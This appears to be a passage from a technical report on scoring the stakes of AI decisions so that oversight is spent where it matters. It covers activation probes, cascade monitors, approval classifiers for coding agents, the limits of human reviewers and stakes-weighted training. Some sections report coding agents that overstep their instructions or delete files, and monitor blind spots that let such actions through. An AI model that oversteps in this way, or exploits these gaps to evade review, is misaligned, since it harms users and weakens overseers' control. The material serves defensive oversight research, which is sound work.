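The study with ten people is closer to the oversight problem. Each participant supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. Over 350 time steps, the robots completed 9.2 insertions on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also matched the most pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, 33.0 compared with 20.9 for LazyDAgger and 17.7 for SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they had to skip the game and watch all three robots, and the robots still completed only 5.1 insertions. A person who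 looks when a reasonably good score calls for it can therefore do better than one who tries to watch everything.

All of these robots could fail without serious consequences, and their failures gave the Q-function plenty of examples. An agent that manages a company's servers can't learn the risk of wiping a database in the same way.

### Safety margins from simulated mistakes

A simulator can provide examples of mistakes without real damage. Grushin and colleagues used one to test how far they could trust a quick estimate of criticality. They ran 1,000 episodes of a game and picked one moment from each. At each moment they recorded the quick estimate, then simulated the loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half the moments at random and spread the other half across the range of estimates. Random choice alone would have produced few high estimates, because these are rare,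 and an even spread alone would have included too few of the many low-scored moments where false negatives occur.

For each value p of the quick estimate and each number n of random actions, they calculated b(p, n), the 95th percentile of the simulated loss. A user then chooses a tolerable loss ζ, and the safety margin is the largest n for which

b(p, n′) ≤ ζ for every tested n′ up to n

A margin of 4 means, with about 95% confidence, that the agent could take four random actions and lose no more than ζ on average. Grushin and colleagues tested this bound on 200 held-out moments, and it held 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, the agent and n.

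The 95th percentile gives some protection against false negatives. If many low-scored moments turn out to be critical, they push up the bound and shrink the margin, so reviewers get more moments to check. But this works only when critical moments make up more than about 5% of those with similar scores. If 2% of low-scored moments are disastrous, the 95th percentile barely moves, however disastrous they are. A user could use the 99.99th percentile instead, but 1,000 simulated moments are far too few to estimate it.

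The researchers then looked at what happened just before real losses in Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies. They tested two agents, named A3C and APE-X after their training methods. In 47% of the A3C agent's deaths, the quick estimate just beforehand was in the top 5% of all moments, or equivalently the lowest 5% of safety margins. For the APE-X agent, the figure was only 22%, which *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) had already reported.

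A reviewer who watched a random 5% of moments would be present for about 5% of deaths, so the scores did roughly nine and four times better than chance. These results do not show whether a person could have saved the ship, because no people took part and the last moment before a death may be too late to help. The margins did start to shrink before that moment, however. With a tolerance of one point of discounted reward, the A3C agent's average margin was 9.2 random actions over whole games, 3.4 at four steps before a death and 2.5 at one step before.

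Grushin and colleagues also estimated the stakes differently for the two agents. APE-X learns Q-values, so they used the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. For A3C, they used the gap between the log-probabilities of its most and least likely actions, which measures how strongly the agent prefers one move. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between 47% and 22% comes from the agents and how much from the scores.

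In Pong, the A3C agent averaged more than 20 points out of a possible 21, yet its network's estimates of importance were too low for situations it scored between 4 and 8. An agent can evidently play almost perfectly and still estimate poorly which moments matter. To correct for this, the researchers kept the bound from falling as the quick estimate rises, so a situation scored at 5 gets at least as high a bound as one scored at 3. They could find the underestimated range only because they had simulated moments at every level of the score. Earlier tests of criticality measures mostly disrupted the agent at its highest-scored moments, which can reveal false positives but not false negatives.

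### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Developers can't replay a conversation with a real user a thousand times, so they usually train monitors for language models on labelled text. A language model converts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model already computes them to produce its answer, so running the probe adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language models used as monitors with similar accuracy.

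Their main probe has two learned vectors, θ_q and θ_v. If a_i is the activation for token i, the score before conversion to a probability is

Σ_i w_i (θ_v · a_i), with weights w_i proportional to exp(θ_q · a_i)

The vector θ_v measures how strongly each token suggests high stakes, and θ_q sets how much that token counts. In one of the paper's examples, the word "jammer" suggested high stakes, but "research" and "purposes" carried more weight, so the message scored low.

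McKenzie and colleagues use *high-stakes* to mean that the context suggests the model's output could have serious consequences. This definition is closest to severity. A conversation about chemotherapy doses is high-stakes regardless of whether the model's answer is correct or a reviewer could improve it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. It invented pairs of situations, one serious and one trivial, then wrote about 8,000 messages that people in those situations might send. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and reported its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded messages rated from 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence, and tried to remove those whose stakes were obvious from a single word such as "trivial".

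For testing, the researchers used six existing collections, including medical notes, conversations with harmful requests, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too. They again dropped the ambiguous cases, then balanced each collection so that half its cases were high-stakes.

On average across the six collections, the probe ranked a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time, and the best language-model monitor did so about 93% of the time. The gap was wider when the threshold allowed only 1% of low-stakes cases to raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best monitor detected 55%.

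Some of the misses follow patterns. Serious requests scored lower when they used humour or ethical-sounding language ("responsible money laundering"), and so did a request to harass people when it was buried in a request for a holiday itinerary. The probe also often missed cases in a collection about software tools, where the stakes could depend on facts outside the text. For example, giving out a stock price is routine in most settings, but it can matter a great deal if the model is supplying a trading firm. More training data may help with some of this. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its accuracy, though developers would still have to find and label them.

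### When high-stakes cases are rare

The balanced test sets make the probe look more useful to reviewers than it would be in practice, because most real conversations are harmless. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are high-stakes, and the detection rates stay the same. The probe then catches 43 of the 100 and misses 57. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations.

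| Cases | Monitor | Caught | Missed | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-stakes, 1,000 low-stakes | Probe | 430 | 570 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 high-stakes, 99,900 low-stakes | Probe | 43 | 57 | 999 | 4% |
| 100 high-stakes, 99,900 low-stakes | Best language model | 55 | 45 | 999 | 5% |

Reviewers with time for only 100 of the 1,042 flagged conversations would find about four high-stakes ones if they picked at random. They could do better by starting with the highest scores, though the published figures don't show how much better. Without the probe, 100 conversations picked at random from the full 100,000 would include a high-stakes one only about a tenth of the time. The probe works well for saving reviewers' effort, but even if they read every conversation it flagged, they would not find the 57 high-stakes ones it missed.

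These figures are probably optimistic. Live traffic includes the ambiguous cases that the researchers removed, and there is no reason to expect 43% detection or 1% false alarms on those. When flags only lead to further analysis, McKenzie and colleagues suggest a looser threshold, with false alarms on 20% to 40% of low-stakes cases. That would catch substantially more of the 100, but even at 20% it would produce about 20,000 false flags, which is too many for people to read, so another model has to read them.

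### Which cases get a second check

McKenzie and colleagues tested such an arrangement, known as a cascade. The probe scores every case, a language model rechecks some of them, and the final score for those is the average of the two. To choose which cases to recheck, they ranked all of them by probe score and took the k% closest to the median, meaning those between the percentiles

50 − k/2 and 50 + k/2

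This worked well in tests. One cascade that rechecked 40% of cases with its language model was as accurate as the language model running on every case. In a balanced test set, the median score lies roughly where the high-stakes and low-stakes cases meet, so the probe is least sure about cases near it.

When only 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, the conversation with the median score is a typical harmless one. Rechecking the 10% closest to the median covers the 10,000 conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The 1,042 flagged conversations are in the top 1.04%, so the language model rechecks none of them and all 999 false flags remain. A high-stakes conversation that narrowly escaped flagging, at the 97th percentile, gets a second check only if at least 94% of conversations are rechecked. One that the probe confidently scored as harmless, at the 10th percentile, keeps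 its low score unless at least 80% are rechecked. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend routing by the median in a deployed system.

If the same 10,000 rechecks went to the highest-scoring conversations instead, the language model could clear many of the false flags and recover any missed conversations that the probe had ranked in the top tenth. It would still not see the conversation at the 10th percentile. Finding that conversation requires a check that doesn't depend on the probe's score, such as a random check.

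### How coding agents select actions for approval

AI developers use similar cascades to decide which of a coding agent's actions need approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses a two-stage classifier to judge actions that its fixed rules don't let through. The first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage is slower and reasons about the actions the filter flags.

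On Anthropic's test data, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut the harmless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The slower check receives only actions that the filter flagged, so it can wrongly clear a dangerous action but can't catch one that the filter passed. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

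In this "auto mode," a person is involved only occasionally. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. As of November 12, 2026, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

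OpenAI first restricts its coding agent, Codex, to a *sandbox*, an environment in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the requests that trigger a check, including running a command outside the sandbox, using a blocked network connection, editing files outside the chosen folder and visiting a new website. A separate reviewing agent then approves or denies the request. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

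Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewing agent approves | 713 |
| Reviewing agent denies, Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewing agent denies, Codex stops and asks the user | 3 |

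At these rates, an agent that makes ten million decisions a week would stop for a person about 3,000 times, well within a budget of ten thousand reviews. The reviewing agent would handle 720,000 requests, and 9.28 million actions would run with no review. People would see only requests that the reviewing agent had denied, so they would miss any dangerous ones it approved by mistake. In tests on synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% and let the rest through.

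The sandbox is also an estimate of stakes, though not a learned one. It treats every action permitted inside the boundary as low-stakes. That is reasonable for most of them, but an agent can delete the only copy of a week's work from the project folder without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewing agent evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox. When too many harmless requests need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the boundary first, with narrow exceptions for common safe tasks, and warns against broad exceptions such as allowing every command that begins with "python".

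A user's request for a command can also make its stakes harder to see. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. The user had authorised the commands without knowing about these effects, and the text of the commands didn't reveal them. The paper's approach is to run a command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. For the database, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The report adds information that even a closer reading of the command couldn't provide, but the approach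 works only for effects that appear in a sandbox, which rules out harms such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### What reviewers do with the cases they get

Even a perfect score helps only if the reviewer recognises the problem, and hidden consequences mislead people as well as classifiers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often review succeeds.

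*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests violated the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that depended on earlier steps. One group saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. Another saw the original instructions, the relevant history and a statement of the combined consequence.

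| | Ordinary prompt | Consequences laid out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Much of the benefit came from the extra information, regardless of how it was arranged. A third group saw the same facts as a plain chronological log and approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. The difference between that and 24.2% could be due to chance.

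The better display also takes longer to review. At the median times, a reviewer can get through about 221 ordinary prompts an hour or 108 detailed ones. If unsafe requests are equally common in both, reviewers catch about a fifth more of them per hour with the ordinary prompts. The detailed display is worth the extra time when a stakes model has already narrowed the queue to what reviewers have time for, since each dangerous request then gets a much better check. But when nearly all requests are harmless, reviewers using the detailed display would wrongly refuse about 142 in every thousand, compared with 83 for the ordinary prompt.

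Letting people set the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

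The rule-writers blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people asked about every action, about 11 instead of 18, so prompt fatigue alone can't explain the result. The groups differed in several ways, and Yan's study wasn't designed to separate the causes, but the result is a reason not to assume that people review a shorter queue more carefully.

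A human reviewer may also miss the same cases as the automated one. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, these rates would have been about the same. Multiplying the miss rates of a model and a person is therefore likely to overestimate their combined reliability.

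Part of the difficulty is that people don't fully agree on what is risky. When McKenzie and colleagues rated samples from their own test sets, pairs of annotators agreed on high or low stakes only 78% of the time, even though GPT-4o had already removed the cases it classified as ambiguous. If each annotator had called half the cases high-stakes, that would be an agreement score of about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Three annotators in Yan's study agreed more closely on what tools do, scoring 0.88 when they sorted 120 software tools by type of action.

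*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found a similar score of 0.52 for 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded people, so this is weak evidence about human disagreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45, which suggests much of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate. A stakes model trained on one person's labels will also learn that person's risk tolerance.

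Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first C reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With C at 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer.

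Those percentages aren't a guide for real systems, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve and about two-thirds of the 125 actions deserved review, a far higher share than in ordinary work. But the general point follows from arithmetic. If H(n) of the n cases sent to reviewers are dangerous, and reviewers catch a share d(n) of those, they stop H(n)d(n) dangerous cases. A longer queue therefore helps only if H grows by a larger factor than d shrinks.

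Suppose that loosening the probe's threshold raised the number of high-stakes conversations in the queue from 43 to 90, and the total from about 1,000 to 20,000. If reviewers' detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers over a long session of approving commands, they would catch about seven high-stakes conversations with the short queue and four or five with the long one. The rates for reading conversations could be quite different. A developer would need to measure them at the queue length reviewers will face, because applying fresh reviewers' rate to both queues would make the longer one look twice as good.

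## Training that concentrates on consequential states

A stakes score can also be used to choose which decisions a system learns from. A false negative in review leaves a high-stakes decision unchecked, but in training it may mean the system never learns to handle that kind of decision. If the score is learned in the same training, it may never improve on those decisions either. Both problems are much more likely if low-scored states are excluded from training than if they only get less of it.

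### Advice on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach another agent to play Pac-Man. The teacher could suggest at most 1,000 moves over the student's 1,000 training games, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher gave advice only in states where the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values exceeded a threshold.

For students with the more capable design, giving all the advice at the start was no better than giving none, but giving the same amount in high-gap states helped significantly. The advantage was small, and Torrey and Taylor chose the best of ten thresholds for each pair of agents, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. Students learned even faster when they announced each move before making it and the teacher gave advice only on mistakes in important states. This fits the case for headroom, since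 advice changes nothing if the student was already going to choose well.

These teachers had finished learning, so their Q-values were probably about as good as such scores get. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) tried the idea with teams of three agents that advised one another while still learning. The agents had to spread out over three landmarks on a grid. The table shows the area under each team's learning curve, which is larger when a team learns faster, for a budget of 5,000 pieces of advice per agent.

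| Team | No advice | Advice at the start | Advice in high-gap states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One novice, two with more training | 68.3 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Three agents trained on different layouts | 105.5 | 112.7 | 107.3 |

Advice in high-gap states raised the area by about 2% for both teams, which could be due to chance. For the second team, ignoring the score and advising early raised it by 7%. İlhan and colleagues suggest that the score may have been inaccurate for agents that had learned on different layouts.

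A bad score does limited harm here, because the student also learns from states where it gets no advice. Zhan and Taylor (2015) proved in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* that, under standard conditions, a finite amount of advice cannot change what the student eventually learns. The main condition is that the student keeps trying every action in every state, which a finite number of suggestions doesn't prevent.

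Karino and colleagues added a similar protection when they used their criticality score to guide an agent's exploration. In the 10% of states with the highest scores, the agent took its best-known action 95% of the time and explored the other 5% of the time, because its estimates might still be wrong. In their cliff maze, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route fell from 22,815 to 6,450.

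### Dense reinforcement learning

Other methods remove low-scored states from training. Feng and colleagues introduced *dense reinforcement learning* in *Nature* in 2023 to speed up the safety testing of automated vehicles. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly every moment of driving contains no information about them. If a learner updates on every moment, the few useful updates are easily lost among the rest.

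Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, adapted the method to learn Q(s, a), here the probability of a crash when the surrounding vehicles take action a in state s. They start each simulated run in a critical state and apply the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ν · δ · 1[s is critical]

where ν is the learning rate and δ is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on what happened next. The last factor is 1 in critical states and 0 elsewhere, so an uncritical state never changes its value. The method also joins up the critical states on either side of the removed ones, which shortens the chain along which information about a crash has to travel back.

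To decide which states are critical, Yang and colleagues use *surrogates*, simple driver models that stand in for the vehicle under test. A state counts as critical if at least one surrogate has some chance of crashing from it. All Q-values start at zero, which is already correct for states that cannot lead to a crash, so skipping those states causes no error. Yang and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true crash probabilities if, among other conditions, the surrogates' critical states include every critical state of the real vehicle. If a critical state of the real vehicle is not among them, its estimate stays at zero however long the training runs.

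They demonstrated a related failure by building a test environment from a single, cautious surrogate and using it to test a less cautious vehicle. The estimated crash rate never converged to the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, probably because the environment left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious vehicle.

To remedy this, they combined cautious, normal and aggressive surrogates and used dense reinforcement learning to fit the mixture to each vehicle. Measuring the crash rate of three vehicles in overtaking scenarios took 70 to 157 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and 43 to 46 times fewer with the fitted mixtures. Most of this reduction came from concentrating on critical moments rather than from fitting the mixture, because an equal mixture of the surrogates already needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests. One of the three vehicles was identical to one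 of the surrogates, which guaranteed that no critical state was missing for it, but a developer with a new vehicle has no such guarantee.

### What dropping a state does to the gradient

The same condition applies when the system learns a policy directly. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy π in the direction

g = E[Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A(s_t, a_t)]

Here A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The gradient symbol ∇ stands for the change in the policy's parameters that raises the action's log-probability fastest. Collecting the terms for each state gives

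g = Σ_s d(s) g(s)

where d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and g(s) is the average of ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) over the policy's actions there. Dropping a state removes d(s) g(s) from the sum, so the gradient stays unbiased only if that term is zero.

For a state with two actions, the term has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the policy picks the better action, controlled by one parameter through the usual logistic function, and let Δ be the difference between the two Q-values. Then

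g(s) = p(1 − p)Δ

This is zero if the choice makes no difference, which is the case dense reinforcement learning relies on. It is also close to zero if the policy is nearly certain of its choice, even if that choice is wrong.

Suppose a server agent makes two kinds of decision. In 90% of cases it chooses a log format, and the better choice is worth 1 unit more than the worse one. In the other 10% it changes backup settings, and the better choice is worth 100 units more. At first it chooses correctly half the time in both. A stakes model estimates this difference in value correctly for log formats but puts it at 0.5 for backup settings. Training drops every state where the estimated difference is below 0.8. The table shows how much each kind of decision contributes to the gradient under this rule and three others.

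| Training data | Log formats | Backup settings |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, as they occur | 0.225 | 2.5 |
| Backup settings dropped | 0.225 | 0 |
| Backup settings cut to 1% of samples, with weights | 0.225 | 2.5 |
| Backup settings cut to 1% of samples, without weights | 0.248 | 0.25 |

With backup settings dropped from the training data, the agent learns to choose log formats and gains 0.45 units per decision. Training then appears to have finished, because the gradient from the remaining data is close to zero. But the agent still gets half its backup settings wrong, losing an average of 5 units per decision. If the stakes model takes its scores from Q-values that the same training updates, the estimated gap for backup settings also stays at 0.5, so the next round of training drops them again.

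The agent's behaviour in a dropped state can also get worse, because a neural network uses the same parameters in many states. Suppose the agent learns a single habit of asking for confirmation, which it applies to both log formats and backup settings. Asking wastes 1 unit for a log format, which is 90% of decisions, and saves 100 units for a backup setting, which is the other 10%. The habit is therefore worth an average of −0.9 + 10 = 9.1 units per decision, so training should strengthen it. If backup settings are dropped, only the −0.9 remains, and training removes the habit for both kinds of decision.

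### Uneven sampling with weights

A developer can concentrate training on some states without this bias by sampling them unevenly and then correcting for it. If training draws states with frequency q(s) instead of d(s), each sample gets the weight d(s)/q(s), and the average becomes

Σ_s q(s) · [d(s)/q(s)] · g(s) = Σ_s d(s) g(s)

which is the original gradient. In the example, backup settings fall from 10% of decisions to 1% of samples, so each one counts ten times. The correction works only if q(s) is above zero wherever a state contributes something, because no weight can restore a state that never appears.

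A wrong score then reduces precision. In 1,000 samples, the number of backup settings would typically vary by about 9% around its average at the natural rate, and by about 31% at the reduced rate. The agent would learn about these settings more slowly and erratically, but in the right direction.

Without the weights, training optimizes a different objective, in which each state counts in proportion to q(s). With backup settings at 1% of samples, asking for confirmation is worth −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 units, so training hardly reinforces it. At 0.5% it is worth about −0.5, and training removes it. Oversampling dangerous states without weights instead makes the agent more cautious than its stated objective requires. Some developers may want that extra caution, but they could get it more openly by raising the penalty for harm.

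In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) trained simulated drivers among other vehicles of varying aggressiveness. Two of their methods drew aggressiveness evenly from the same range, which made extreme drivers far more common than in real traffic. Only one used weights to correct for this.

| Test | Success without weights | Success with weights | Collisions without weights | Collisions with weights |
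|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial traffic | 66% | 88% | 33% | 11% |
| Real intersections | 75% | 85% | 23% | 13% |
| Real roundabouts | 79% | 75% | 15% | 18% |

The weights helped in two of the three settings. The small loss at roundabouts may be noise, since results there varied a lot. Although the weights preserve the objective in theory, they don't guarantee a better driver after limited training.

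In their main method, Arief and colleagues repeatedly searched for the kinds of traffic in which the current driver did worst and added them to the weighted training mixture. Over three rounds, success rose from 83% to 93% at intersections and from 73% to 82% at roundabouts. The method also removed scenarios that the driver had not learned after a few rounds. This saves effort on unavoidable crashes, but the judgement that a scenario is unlearnable is itself an estimate, and if it is wrong, training drops a dangerous scenario because the driver was bad at it.

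### Consequential tokens in language models

Language models learn to reason by a similar process. The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely. Many methods give every token in a solution the same credit, although most tokens hardly affect the result.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, selected tokens by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. In a sample of over a million tokens from mathematical solutions, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, while the lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words or formulas. They trained models using the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table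 gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse. Dropping those tokens did not hurt performance on average and helped the larger models, even though it biases the gradient. Wang and colleagues think it helped by keeping the models exploring more varied solutions. The largest model's answers also became 24% longer, and the extra reasoning may account for some of its gain.

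The expression p(1 − p)Δ suggests why dropping low-entropy tokens does little harm: when the model is nearly certain, p(1 − p) is tiny. But it is also tiny when the model is confidently wrong, even if the stakes are high. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of taking an action that is 100 units worse than the alternative. This state contributes 0.1 to the gradient, less than the 0.25 from an even choice with only 1 unit at stake. Ordinary training would correct the mistake slowly, and training that drops low-entropy states would correct it only by accident, through shared parameters. If such a mistake were rare, it would hardly affect scores on mathematics benchmarks, which count every wrong answer equally.

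*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more direct way to measure consequences, which Microsoft researchers used in training their Phi-4 model. They looked for *pivotal tokens*, which sharply change the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. They estimated this probability at a given point by letting the model finish the solution many times and checking the results. *Pivotal token search* compares the probability at the two ends of a passage. It skips the passage if the difference is below a threshold. Otherwise it splits the passage and repeats the test on each part, until it reaches single tokens. The researchers then trained Phi-4 on pairs of alternative tokens at those points, one that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it.

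In one example, GPT-4o began a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of success. A single token made success likely, and a later one put the solution at risk again. The model had given the later token a probability of 12% and its main alternative 88%, so the entropy there was about 0.37. Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.672 would have excluded it. The comparison is rough because they studied different models, but the example shows that a choice can be pivotal even when the model is fairly confident.

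The search can also miss pivotal tokens. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 20% within a passage and recovers to 60% by the end, the two ends match and the search doesn't examine the passage further. The researchers also kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. This filter makes sense for teaching mathematics, but a developer looking for rare disasters would need tasks that it excludes, such as one that goes right 99.9% of the time.

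### Accuracy of learned values

Finishing each solution many times takes a lot of compute. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, instead estimates advantages using a neural network that predicts the chance of success, called a *value network* or critic. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate these estimates are. They took partial solutions to mathematics problems by a model with seven billion parameters and sampled 256 completions from each step to get a close estimate of the true value. Most steps barely changed the chance of success.

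When Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the value network five possible next steps, it did little better than chance at scoring the best one highest for most of training, even though it did well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. Its errors were also larger later in the solution, where the text was less like what it had seen in training.

A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second if it has learned only which problems are easy. Suppose half the problems have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, and each step moves the chance up or down by 10 points. A network that predicts from the problem alone would explain 94% of the variance in true values but would be useless for finding consequential steps.

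Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the network with the average result of nine sampled completions from each step. These averages identified the best next step far more reliably. Each round of training took longer, but the 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and a smaller model did so in a third of the time.

More recent work finds the same weakness. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which the critic predicts almost no change between neighbouring steps even where sampled values shift sharply. In a simple maze game, the flattening worsened as the maze grew. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which the critic's estimate did not fall at the step where an error occurred, even though the error later led to a contradiction.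 A stakes model built on such a critic would tend to underrate the decisions that matter most, because a decision's stakes are the change in value that depends on it.

Even a critic that ranks cases well can give misleading scores. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), 100 more training steps improved a critic's ranking of attempts but moved the best threshold from 0.46 to 1.08. Precision at the threshold already in use fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Anyone who retrains a stakes model would therefore need to set its review threshold again.

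Better critics may be possible. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that conventional critics don't improve reliably with size, while one that reasons in words before scoring is more accurate, ranks better and handles unfamiliar problems better. As of October 2026, *S3AC* (2026) still describes reliable value estimates for long reasoning as a challenge, partly because early training provides few examples of long, correct solutions.

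Sampling avoids the critic's errors, but it requires returning to the same point repeatedly, as measuring true criticality does. This is easy with a half-finished proof but impossible after an agent has sent a real email. Sampling also tends to miss rare outcomes, as random testing does. If a step leads to disaster one time in a thousand, even 256 completions have only about a 23% chance of including one.

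## Estimating rare failures by sampling where they are expected

When engineers test aircraft and vehicles, failures are often too rare to wait for, so they use *importance sampling*. They simulate dangerous situations more often than these occur in reality, then correct the results for the oversampling.

### Drawing cases and weighting the results

Suppose developers test their server agent on simulated tasks before releasing it. Database migrations make up 1% of its real work, and one migration in 1,000 goes disastrously wrong. No other kind of task ever does, so the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the developers simulate 100,000 tasks in the same proportions as the real work, they should expect only one failure.

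With importance sampling, they could make half of the simulated tasks migrations. Write p(x) for the natural probability of a test case x and q(x) for its probability under the altered distribution, the *proposal distribution*. The developers now expect about 50 failures in 100,000 tests. To correct for drawing so many migrations, they multiply each result by the *likelihood ratio*

W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

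A migration gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is the average of the weighted results,

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ W(x_i) C_i

where C_i is 1 if test i failed and 0 otherwise. Fifty failures with a weight of 0.02 add up to 1, and dividing by 100,000 tests gives 1 in 100,000, the true rate.

These weights correct for uneven sampling, as the weights used in training do. As before, q(x) cancels in the average, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average. This also requires the developers to keep some chance of drawing every task that can fail, though they can leave out tasks that never do.

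An estimate can be unbiased and still vary too much to be useful. For rare failures, the usual measure of this is the *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true rate. With random testing it is

√((1 − μ) / (μn))

where μ is the true rate and n is the number of tests. This is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the example of a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take 10¹¹ random tests.

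In the migration example, 100,000 random tests give an estimate with a relative error of 100%. Importance sampling reduces the error to 14% with the same number of tests, while random testing would need five million tests to do so.

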